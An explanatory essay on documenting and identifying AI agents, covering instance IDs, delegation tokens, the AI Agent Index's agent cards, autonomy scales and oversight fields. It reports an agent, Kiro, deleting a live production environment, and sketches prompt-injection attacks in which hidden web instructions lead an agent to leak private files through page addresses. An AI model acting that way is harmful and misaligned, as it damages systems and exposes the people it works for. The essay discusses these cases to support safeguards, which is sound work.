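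The ID would go directly to the user, the services the agent contacts and the other agents it deals with. Auditors and regulators would get it from those recipients or from records. The deployer could hide some attributes from some readers, for example by showing the user's identity only to government authorities. A service that receives an ID should pass it on to people the action affects, so a bank that handles an agent's payment would show the ID to the payee. Deployers would have to decide how long an ID stays readable after the instance stops.

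### Working through a complaint

Suppose one of the company's twenty purchasing agents gets stuck and places the same order for paper six times overnight. The supplier ships two of the orders before anyone notices, then complains. How much the supplier can find out depends on what information the agent left behind.

| Information | Where it leads | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The developer and the model card | Who ran the agent, and whether the name is true, since any program can send it |
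| User account | The company, as the supplier's customer | Which of the twenty agents placed the orders, and whether it did the same to other suppliers |
| IP address | A network, and perhaps a subscriber through the internet provider | Which agent it was, since several may share an address and addresses can change |
| Instance ID | One agent and, through the company, its log | Why the agent repeated the order, until someone reads the log |

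With the instance ID, the company can stop the faulty agent and leave the other nineteen running. If two other suppliers report the same ID, they are dealing with the same fault. If the agent is a sub-agent, the ancestor link identifies the agent that created it, which may have given other sub-agents the same bad instruction.

But the supplier could probably settle the bill with the account alone, since it already knows its customer. The instance ID mostly adds a faster way to find and stop the fault.

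The case for IDs seems stronger when nobody knows who is behind an agent. Chan and colleagues imagine someone whose agent creates sub-agents at several deployers to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record, and the police follow the ancestor links back to the original agent and its user. But they concede that the police could instead ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs.

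### Whether the ID is genuine

To rely on an ID, the supplier has to know that it arrived unchanged, that the stated author wrote it, that it belongs to this particular agent, and that the author is trustworthy. An attacker could alter the ID on its way to the supplier, write a false one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing technology can deal with all three. Encrypted web connections protect the ID in transit, a digital signature shows who wrote it, and cryptographic methods can bind it to a particular output, as the C2PA standard already does for claims about where an image came from.

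The paper sets aside whether to trust the author and whether the attributes are accurate. These seem to me the harder problems for documentation, because a signature on a false statement only proves who made it. Honest deployers can also give inaccurate information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so a genuine ID could have linked to an outdated document.

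### Certificates and legal identities

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the ID as part of a larger infrastructure outside the agent, much as traffic lights and license plates are outside the driver. They define an instance to include its tools, memory, and interaction history, which covers most of what the 2024 definition left out. An agent ID is at minimum a unique identifier for the instance. It may also include a system card, certificates, and a link to a legally responsible person or company.

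A certificate is a claim about the agent that somebody vouches for. It could state which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy its user has authorized, how capable it is after any modifications, or how it handles sensitive information. The user, the deployer and an outside auditor each know different things, so it isn't obvious who should make such a claim. Chan and colleagues leave open both this question and when to revoke a certificate. A claim about an agent's future behavior may become less reliable the longer the agent runs.

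The user's legal identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when someone needs it for legal action, or it could confirm only that a real person is responsible.

Certificates can make things worse if nobody checks them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. Research cited in the paper found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, an instance of adverse selection. Agent certificates could have the same problem, so the ID should probably name the certifier and state what it tested, since the word "certified" alone would give the supplier very little information.

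### Who would use IDs, and how they could fail

A deployer or user has little reason to attach an ID unless somebody else wants one. Chan and colleagues expect the demand to come from governments, which already require identity checks for some financial transactions, and from services that want to limit abuse. A user's software might also refuse to deal with agents that lack an ID, as browsers warn people about websites without a valid security certificate. These uses require coordination, because an ID is useful only if the other party can recognize it.

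Like the visibility paper, *IDs for AI Systems* proposes starting with high-impact settings, such as payments and contact with people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in. This is a reasonable compromise, because a complete ban would lock out people who run their own agents, though a slow connection may not stop a patient scammer. Chan and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that a service also used by ordinary programs, which have no IDs, would need some way to tell which of its visitors are agents.

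An attacker who steals an ID can make an innocent user look guilty, and that user may not have the expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore say IDs should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Users can also lend their IDs, or use an agent with an ID to buy something for someone who couldn't get an ID.

An ID system for agents creates new risks even when it works as intended. If records of an agent's activity leak, attackers can pick out agents that handle a lot of money, learn which websites they visit, and plant malicious instructions on those sites. Businesses could follow an ID from site to site, as they follow people with cookies, and try to influence what the agent buys. Longer-lived identifiers increase these risks but are also more useful for investigating incidents.

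### Recording whom an agent acts for

Like a log, an ID can show which agent placed an order without showing that anyone allowed it to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address this by extending OpenID Connect, a widely used protocol for signing in to websites, and OAuth, the protocol by which a user lets one service use their data on another. (Alan Chan is also a co-author of this paper.) They propose three digital records, or tokens:

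| Token | What it carries |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the person, as in an ordinary sign-in |
| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier and, optionally, system documentation, capabilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | References to the other two, the limits of the agent's authority, an expiry date or a way to revoke it, and possibly the agent's goal and an address for audit records |

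The user signs the delegation token, so a service can check that this person gave this agent these powers. For the purchasing agent, the token could include a spending limit that the supplier's software enforces. The limit would have to apply to the total, because a limit per order would not have stopped six identical orders.

South and colleagues also show why an agent's limitations belong in the record. In their example, a doctor uses a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent access to a video assessment it can't process, and the agent makes a recommendation from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had stated the limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the video. Model cards have always had room for limitations, but here another computer system receives the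 information in time to act on it.

Some researchers prefer to define permissions with structured lists of the files, accounts and services an agent may use. Plain-language rules are easier to write, but people and models can interpret terms such as "sensitive data" differently. An AI system could translate the user's instructions into a structured list for the user to check.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension rather than an adopted standard, gives an example of such a record, a token for an email assistant. The token names the assistant's type, model, version, provider and instance ID, the user who delegated the task, and the purpose. It lists the powers to read email, draft email and view a calendar, but not to send email, and it expires after 24 hours. The model, version and provider would fit under Model Details on a model card, and the purpose roughly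 matches Intended Use. The card has no place for the rest, including the list of powers.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) focuses on proving that an agent's description is true. Its Agent Identity Document lists the agent's components and how to verify each one. A trading agent's document, for example, might name the language model and the source of its price data. The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so changing any entry changes the ID. But two running copies with the same document would have the same hash, so telling them apart would take an additional identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for IDs fine-grained enough to distinguish otherwise identical agents.

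*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, finds no widely deployed format that can verify a whole chain of agents, in which one agent passes a task to another. It does describe an existing kind of token that lists the user and the agent separately, so that the agent doesn't appear to be the user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that agents can create further agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority each one acts under. The ancestor links that Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested in 2024 as a simple first test were still not in ordinary use.

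### Official standards work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, received several drafts on agent identity in early 2026. *AIP* (2026) reviews four of them. One proposes a credential that binds an agent's identity to its owner's. This works between two parties but not along a chain of delegation. In another, the authorization section read only "TODO Security." *SoulAuth* (2026), published in September, still cites the owner-binding proposal as an individual draft.

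In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began by asking the public what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and how to bind it to a human identity (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

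NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on those comments, argues that agents need their own unique identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Many people instead give an agent their own password. According to the post, consumer agents will probably be harder to deal with than agents inside a company, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent.

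NIST's planned project would start with the easier case, agents within organizations. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the project would not at first help a supplier that receives an order from an unknown agent. Commercial products don't fill this gap yet either. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, reports that Microsoft, Okta and others were developing agent identity systems with limited ability to work together. In November 2026, the NIST project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments".

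## The first agent card, February 2025

An ID helps a supplier judge an unfamiliar agent only if it leads to a description of that agent. Casper and colleagues designed a form for such descriptions and filled it in themselves for the 67 systems in their AI Agent Index, as those systems stood on 31 December 2024. They published the entries in February 2025 and called each one an "agent card". Chan and colleagues had used the same name in 2024 for information attached to one running instance, whereas the index's cards describe whole products, much as a model card describes a model.

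Each card has 33 fields. Four cover basic facts about the agent, five its developer, seven its components, eight its guardrails and oversight, six its evaluations, and two its ecosystem, meaning its connections to other systems and how much people use it. The last field is for additional notes.

### Which agents have a card

To enter the index, a system had to have a name, handle a diverse range of tasks, and be meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold open-ended conversations and search the web. Casper and colleagues judged how agentic a system was by the four properties from the 2023 paper on agentic systems, such as directness of impact. The system also had to be either a product in commercial or other consequential use, or open source and able to compete with other solutions with very minor changes at most.

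Casper and colleagues could also include systems at their discretion, and did so only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner, an agent that works in a web browser. The rules excluded language models on their own, most kits for building agents, many customer service systems, and OpenAI's Operator, which missed the cutoff by a few weeks.

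Our hypothetical company's two agents probably wouldn't have qualified. The research assistant does little that ChatGPT-4o couldn't do, and the purchasing agent does only one job. Both also run inside a company, where outside researchers would struggle to find them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the index probably over-represents publicly available agents compared with internal ones. This is a serious gap because internal agents may well have the most direct access to a company's money and records.

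The rule against language models was not applied strictly. One of the AI Agent Index's 67 cards, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, covers an Anthropic language model that can operate a computer from screenshots. The researchers described it as a language model without scaffolding in the card's field for reasoning, planning and memory.

Casper and colleagues looked for agents between August 2024 and January 2025, using web searches, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists. They drafted each card from public information, then asked the agent's developer for feedback and corrections, with a 36% response rate. They edited the drafts using the replies and cited archived copies of most web pages so that readers could check the sources. Where they found nothing, they wrote "None" or "Unknown".

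### What an agent can see, do and connect to

An agent's observation space is everything it can read or sense while it works. The AI Agent Index's *Magentic One* card, which covers a Microsoft system for open-ended tasks on the web and on a computer, lists full access to a filesystem and a web browser. This access is risky because an agent may take instructions as well as facts from what it reads. An attacker could hide text on any website the agent visits, telling it to leak any file it can open. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the entry is images of computer screens and text. This describes the formats the model accepts but not whose screen it will see, which depends on where a customer runs it.

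The action space is everything an agent can change or trigger, including its tools. Magentic-One can browse and post on the web, run file commands, and write and run code. Because a program can do almost anything the computer's permissions allow, a short list of tools may describe a very large action space. The card has no prompt for the permissions or limits on each tool. Reward Reports already had a place for a system's observations and actions, so these two fields are new only compared with the model card.

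A single field covers how the agent reasons, plans and remembers. The entry for Magentic-One describes an "Orchestrator" agent that directs four others, which browse the web, handle files, write code and run commands. An investigator could use this to work out whether a fault began in the planning or in one of the specialized agents. The entry doesn't mention memory, which the field is also meant to cover. Separate fields would make such omissions easier to spot, which matters most for agents that save notes between sessions, like the purchasing agent.

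Another field records whether outsiders can obtain the scaffold. A model card may state the model's licence, but the model alone isn't enough to reproduce an agent's behavior. Microsoft published Magentic-One's scaffold. The AI Agent Index's card for Devin, Cognition AI's software engineering agent, lists the scaffold as closed source. An outside researcher could test Devin as a customer but couldn't inspect or change the scaffold that runs its tools.

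The monitoring and shutdown field covers notable ways to stop the agent if someone sees it behaving harmfully. The Magentic-One entry is "Logs are kept while the system runs." The Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry is Anthropic's advice to run agents on a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the user's own). Logs help someone notice a problem, and a virtual machine limits the damage, but neither stops the agent. On the AI Agent Index's cards for Devin and Mariner, the entry is "Unknown". None of the four cards identifies who can stop the agent or what happens to unfinished work, though Shavit and colleagues thought a deployer should settle both in advance. Four cards out of 67 are weak evidence about the rest, but Casper and colleagues chose Magentic-One as their sample card partly because it was well documented.

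The interoperability field lists the tools and other systems an agent can work with. Devin connects to Slack (workplace messaging), GitHub (shared code) and Linear (project tracking). Its action-space entry lists only work in its browser, code editor and command line. But an agent with a GitHub connection can presumably change shared code there, so a reader needs both fields to learn what Devin can affect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the interoperability entry is the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting a model to many different apps. Because the protocol isn't limited to a fixed list of apps, only the deployer could say which ones a particular agent uses.

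### The agent card beside the model card

The table below compares all 33 fields with the nine sections of the 2019 model card. "Widened" means the model card has a related field but the agent card covers more, usually because it describes a whole system or the company behind it.

| Agent card field | Nearest model-card field | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Website; short description | Model Details: basic facts, link to more | Unchanged |
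| Intended uses | Intended Use | Unchanged, but with no prompts for users or out-of-scope uses |
| Dates deployed | Model Details: date | Widened from development to release |
| Developer's website and legal name | Model Details: developer | Unchanged |
| Developer's entity type and country | Model Details: developer | Widened |
| Safety policies | Ethical Considerations, for the model only | New |
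| Backend model | Model Details: version and type | Widened, since an agent may use several models |
| Public specification of intended behavior | Intended Use | Widened |
| Reasoning, planning and memory | Model Details: type | New |
| Observation space | Factors, loosely | New |
| Action space and tools | None | New |
| User interface | None | New |
| Development cost and compute | None | New |
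| Availability of weights, data and code (three fields) | Model Details: licence; Training Data | Widened |
| Availability of scaffolding | None | New |
| Availability of documentation | Model Details: link to more | Unchanged |
| Controls and guardrails | Ethical Considerations: mitigations | Widened |
| Customer and usage restrictions | Intended Use: out-of-scope uses | Widened from advice to restrictions on customers |
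| Monitoring and shutdown | None | New |
| Benchmark results | Metrics, Evaluation Data, Quantitative Analyses | Narrower |
| Bespoke testing, such as demos | Quantitative Analyses | Widened |
| Developer's safety evaluations | Ethical Considerations; Quantitative Analyses | Widened |
| Outside testing: who, how and findings (three fields) | None | New |
| Interoperability | None | New |
| Usage statistics | None | New |
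| Additional notes | Caveats and Recommendations | Unchanged |

On this count, 13 fields are new, 12 are wider, seven are unchanged and one is narrower. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a generous reader could put a company's safety policies under Ethical Considerations and count that field as wider.

The narrower benchmark field takes up little of the table, but it matters because it omits the breakdown of results that Mitchell and colleagues made central to the model card. Magentic-One's entry has only three scores on tests of how well agents carry out tasks: 38% on GAIA, 27.7% on AssistantBench and 32.8% on WebArena. Agents need a breakdown too, because if our purchasing agent read prices per box correctly but prices per ream badly, an overall score would hide the difference. An agent card therefore works better alongside a model card than instead of one, and readers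 can use the backend model field to find the right model card.

A developer can also cover some agent behavior in a model card. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* includes an evaluation of computer use, an ability that matters mainly when the model is part of an agent. A deployer can learn from it how well the model operated a computer in Anthropic's tests, but not what any deployer has connected the model to.

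### The two agents, filled in

The company from the earlier examples can now describe its two agents separately. These are the fields most relevant to the comparison:

| Field | Research assistant | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Backend model | The licensed language model | The same |
| Availability of weights and scaffolding | Neither is public | The same |
| Benchmark results | The model developer's published scores | The same |
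| Intended uses | Finding and summarizing information for staff | Keeping the company supplied |
| Reasoning, planning and memory | Plans a search; keeps nothing after the session | Plans orders from stock levels; saves notes on suppliers |
| Observation space | The open web and a shared folder | Stock database, suppliers' websites, receipts |
| Action space and tools | Searches, opens documents, writes a summary for its user | Places orders and pays from the company's account |
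| User interface | A chat window | None during a run; staff see the orders afterwards |
| Controls and guardrails | Read-only access to the folder | No approval step before payments |
| Monitoring and shutdown | The user watches and can close the session | Detailed logs kept for a year; the finance manager can block payments |
| Interoperability | Search engine, file storage | Stock database, suppliers' ordering systems, bank |

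The first three rows match, and the other eight differ. The benchmark results match only because the company tested neither agent and copied the model's scores. The field as written doesn't prevent this easy mistake. A useful entry would state whether the score is for the model alone or for the finished agent with its tools.

A manager who read the card's rows on actions and guardrails together would have seen that a misread price could lead straight to a payment. The card would not have stopped the purchasing agent from misreading the price of paper and spending $16,800, and the manager still wouldn't know how large a payment could be, because "pays from the company's account" is a complete answer whether the limit is $500 or the whole balance. The card also has no prompt for whose login the agent uses or which actions the company can reverse. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues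 proposed would record some of this.

Even the "read-only" research assistant could leak private files. To open a web page, it has to send the page's address to an outside server. A malicious page could contain instructions to open an address that includes text copied from the shared folder, which would leak that text even though the assistant has no tool for sending messages. A reader can see this risk only by comparing the observation space, which includes both private files and untrusted websites, with the action space.

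According to the AI Agent Index, Devin can use OpenAI's o1 model, and Microsoft also experimented with o1 in Magentic-One, although GPT-4o was the default. A model card for o1 would be the same for both agents. Their agent cards differ on whether the scaffold is public, which outside services the agent connects to, and whether the agent checks with its user. Devin offers to wait for the user's confirmation on complex tasks. Microsoft recommends that whoever runs Magentic-One isolate the agents in containers, watch the logs and keep a human in the loop, but these safeguards are in place only if the user follows the advice.

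### What developers had disclosed

Once the cards were complete, Casper and colleagues counted how many developers had published each kind of information:

| Publicly available information | Systems out of 67 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Code | 33 | 49.3% |
| Safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 | 7.5% |
| External safety evaluations | 6 | 9.0% |

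Developers were much more willing to explain what their agents could do than how they had checked them for safety. The counts of systems with internal and external evaluations differ by only one, which is too small a gap to show which kind is more common. Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, notes that the Foundation Model Transparency Index found a similar pattern among model developers, who disclosed more about capabilities than about safety and later effects.

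The overall figure for published code overstates the share for commercial agents. Of the 18 academic systems, 16 had published code, which leaves 17 of the 49 company systems, or about 35%. Most of the systems with formal, published safety tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Agents from start-ups usually had no published safety results.

Fifty of the 67 agents specialized in software engineering or in operating a computer, so many could cause harm by running code, changing files or acting through a user's accounts. About half of the 67 had first appeared in the second half of 2024, and some of their developers may not have got round to publishing evaluations. That would explain the low numbers, but it would not make the agents safer to use.

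A published evaluation can also lack detail. In the safety field for Magentic-One, the researchers quoted Microsoft's statement that its tests showed "no signs of jailbreak", meaning that nobody had made the system ignore its rules. The quotation doesn't include the number of attempts or a success rate. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet card has more information. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before release, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed it independently. But the researchers noted that the testers had reported results without stating whether the model was safe or fit for release.

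### Cards written from outside

All these figures measure only what researchers could find. A company may run safety tests and never publish them, and most developers didn't reply to the request for corrections. The Mariner card lists "Unknown" under controls and guardrails, but Data Phoenix's *Google's Project Mariner is an agent that browses the web* reports that Mariner must get the user's confirmation before purchases and can act only in active browser tabs. A reader would want to find these controls on the card. "Unknown" at least shows that the information is missing, while "None" could mean either that the developer has no such safeguard or that the researchers found no mention of one.

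Some errors also remained after the review. The Magentic-One card dates the system's announcement to November 2023, but Microsoft's page for *Magentic-One* (2024) is dated a year later, and the card lists a default model from May 2024. On the Mariner card, the entry for observation space is only a web link. Casper and colleagues accept that mistakes are likely among more than 2,200 entries and set up a form for corrections. These errors are minor, but a developer could have fixed them in minutes and would also know many of the answers marked "Unknown".

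Casper and colleagues worry that developers could "game" an index by disclosing only what suits them, which is partly why they didn't score developers. It might be better for developers to fill in the card and for someone else to check it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies could maintain such indices, perhaps as part of wider registries of AI models. Unlike a team of academics, these bodies could also require developers to answer.

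According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, all versions of a named system share one entry, as do configurations with different models, even though they may behave differently. This kept the work manageable, but it means a card can't show which version a safety test covered. If our company gave version 1.2 of its research assistant a payment tool, the assistant would keep its existing card, even though its action space would now resemble the purchasing agent's. A developer that maintains its own cards could avoid this by issuing a new one whenever an agent's tools or permissions change. The template also leaves out real-world safety incidents, so a reader couldn't learn from the card that an earlier version had paid the wrong supplier.

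The card has no graded field for autonomy, which is its most consequential omission. The nearest fields, on controls and on shutdown, hold free text. A reader can learn that Devin offers to wait for confirmation on complex tasks, but not who decides what counts as complex, or how much Devin does between confirmations. Free text also makes it difficult to sort 67 agents by how independently they act, or to require a review of every agent above a certain level. The later edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered fewer agents in more depth, with 45 fields and a separate category for autonomy and control.

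## Recording autonomy and human oversight, 2025

A graded autonomy field needs a scale, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes one with five levels, each named for the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Under this definition, autonomy is a design choice and doesn't follow automatically from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a weak agent that does a simple job unsupervised.

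Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for its own autonomy grade.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels of autonomy to show that autonomy can vary while the model, the tools, the computer the agent runs on and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) stay the same.

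| Level and user's role | Who does the work | Controls the developer must provide | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on demand | The user manages the plan and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Handover of work in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
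| L3, consultant | The agent does most of it and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, not only approval | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4, approver | The agent does it, and involves the user only when it is stuck or the action is risky | Approval requests for consequential actions; adjustable conditions for them | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | The agent does all of it, and the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

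Four questions capture most of what separates each level from the next:

- L1 or L2: can the agent get on with its own share of the task while the user does something else? An L1 agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.
- L2 or L3: can the user take over directly? At L2 the user can edit the agent's work or take control at any point. At L3 the user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
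- L3 or L4: does the agent ask for advice? An L3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. An L4 agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation.
- L4 or L5: can the user influence the work without ending it? At L5 the off switch is the only control.

An approval step by itself doesn't identify an agent's level, because an L1 agent needs approval before every action it suggests, while an L4 agent needs it only for consequential ones. The approver also may not be a person, since Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If a stock-control agent sends requests to a purchasing agent and approves its payments, the purchasing agent is at L4 even though no person approves anything. A field about human oversight therefore has to state whether the approver is a person.

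The autonomy field also has to name the scale it uses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, one of which labels level 2 "AI as a consultant". On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant, at level 3, so "consultant" alone could mean either an AI that responds only when asked or one that does most of the work.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer could communicate an agent's level of autonomy through an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which the agent may operate. The developer would store it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Each certificate would cover one environment and one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools.

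An outside body would issue the certificate. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give this body a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model the autonomy case on the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent didn't behave as the case described, the developer would have to submit a new version of the agent, the case or both.

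The certificate has no fixed expiry date, but a change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate it. For example, if the developer adds a tool that can edit a database, the agent may face new situations where it should seek approval. The developer would then repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change is minor. Chan, Wei and colleagues had left open who should vouch for claims about an agent and when to revoke them, and the certificate is a reasonable answer to both questions for autonomy. It would be hard to apply when the agent's builder rents the model from another company, since that company can update the model without the builder noticing.

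I'm less convinced by how Feng and colleagues would measure the level. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it scores at least a threshold $T$ on all of them. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting actions, and then more in each round until the agent reaches $T$. The amount of help in the last round determines the level. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its capability. If the purchasing agent often misreads prices, it might fail alone but pass with a reviewer, and so be graded L4, even though at the company it would still be paying suppliers without asking anyone. A better test for a certificate would be to withhold every approval and see which actions the agent takes anyway.

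### One agent on two scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity is how far an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

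They rate an agent's efficacy with a matrix that combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in: simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through people) or physical. An agent gets E.3 if it has a constrained impact on a physical environment, an intermediate impact on a mediated one or a comprehensive impact on a simulated one.

Of the four systems profiled, AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy, but they differ on every other rating. AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy because it can affect only the game, while Claude gets E.3.

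The two papers share no example systems, but we can grade the purchasing agent on both scales. It pays without approval, staff see its orders afterwards, and the finance manager can block payments.

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L5, observer | Nobody takes part during a run |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.4 of 5 | It handles ordinary orders alone, and a manager can step in |
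| Efficacy | E.3 of 5 | It moves real money, but people ship the goods |
| Goal complexity | GC.3 of 5 | It splits "keep the company supplied" into fairly direct steps |
| Generality | G.2 of 5 | It does a group of closely related tasks |

Some of these grades are debatable. Efficacy is the hardest to assign because a bank payment fits none of the three environments well. It isn't simulated, needs no human intermediary, and involves no physical object. The agent also doesn't meet Feng and colleagues' requirements for L5, because blocking its payments doesn't stop all its activity.

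The five-level scale doesn't record how much is at stake in an agent's actions. If the company capped the agent's spending at $500, the agent would still be L5. Feng and colleagues are aware of this, and treat an agent's tools as a matter of "agency" rather than autonomy. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

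The four-part profile records more about what is at stake but less about how people can intervene. A.4 doesn't identify who can step in or how. A.3, for agents that need a person's input on "critical determinations", could cover both an agent that asks for advice throughout and one that only needs approval, which Feng and colleagues place at different levels. An E.3 rating also doesn't show which of three possible combinations produced it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and suggest that adding reversibility, speed and scale could improve it.

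Such grades are still useful for sorting large numbers of agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for agents at A.1, while those at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. But neither set of grades covers the payment tool, the account or the spending limit, so a reader needs the entry on action space too.

### One product at several levels

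If one agent can run at all five levels with the same model and tools, the level describes a configuration rather than a product. Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that users can control the autonomy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through its settings. An L4 agent should have adjustable approval conditions in any case, so two customers can have quite different safeguards on the same product.

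Suppose the company starts selling its purchasing agent to other firms and adds an approval setting:

| Setting | Level | What happens with the misread paper price |
|---|---|---|
| Staff plan each order and approve every step | L1 | Staff see the order before the agent places it |
| Approval for payments above $5,000 | L4 | It depends on which amount the software checks |
| No approval | L5 | The agent pays $16,800 |

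The middle row is uncertain because the agent estimated that it would pay $1,680. If the software compares that estimate with the limit, it won't request approval, but if it checks the amount the supplier actually charges, it will stop the payment.

A range with defaults would describe this product more informatively than a single level: "L4 by default, with approval above $5,000; users can lower this to L1; only an administrator can select L5." "L4" alone would be wrong for a customer that had turned approvals off, and "L5" alone, the level its certificate would have to allow, would make the product seem riskier than it is for most customers. The developer can fill in the range, but only the deployer knows the current setting, and should log it with each action because it can change. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for rules generally, so that the log includes the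 version of the policy in force at the time.

### What an oversight field must state

Even an exact autonomy level and threshold don't specify what happens to an order after someone approves it or tries to stop it. An oversight field needs at least four entries, and each is easy to fill in too vaguely.

| Question | Vague entry | Useful entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval? | "Consequential actions" | Any payment above $5,000, by the supplier's charge, and the first order from a new supplier |
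| Does an approval persist? | "Users can approve payments" | It covers one payment and expires after 24 hours |
| Who can interrupt the agent? | "Human in the loop" | The finance manager or a named deputy, at any time |
| What happens to work in progress? | "The agent stops" | It cancels unpaid orders and sends staff a list of paid ones; other orders continue |

Approval rules often depend on the agent recognizing when an action is consequential, and Feng and colleagues consider this recognition an open problem. A list of actions and amounts that ordinary software can check is more dependable, although it will miss anything its author didn't foresee. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) covers confirmation before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions, and adjustable limits on automation.

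Whether an approval carries over to later actions matters as much as whether the agent needs one. One of the purchasing agents placed the same order six times overnight. Approval for "orders from this supplier" would have let all six through, while approval for a single payment would have stopped the other five, or at least produced five more requests for someone to question. The field should also state whether an agent running overnight waits, cancels the order or goes ahead when nobody answers.

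The entry on who can interrupt an agent needs to name a person or role with the authority and skills to do it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives an example in which an agent issues a refund and the company later has to show which policy allowed it and who could have stopped it.

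People are most likely to forget the entry on work in progress. Feng and colleagues list what happens after someone uses the off switch as an open question for L5 agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that a stop button can't reverse what an agent has already done, and that an agent may have no defined safe state to stop in. They also report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025. For less drastic cases, *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes holding one action for review while independent work continues, which is why the sample entry deals with other orders separately.

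### What civil-society groups asked developers to record

*Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by the non-profit The Future Society, covers how the AI Act applies to agents. Its four pillars are risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight, according to the notes for an episode of the podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook. The Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*. Whether it requires human oversight of an agent therefore depends on whether the agent's use counts as high-risk, and the oversight requirement applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

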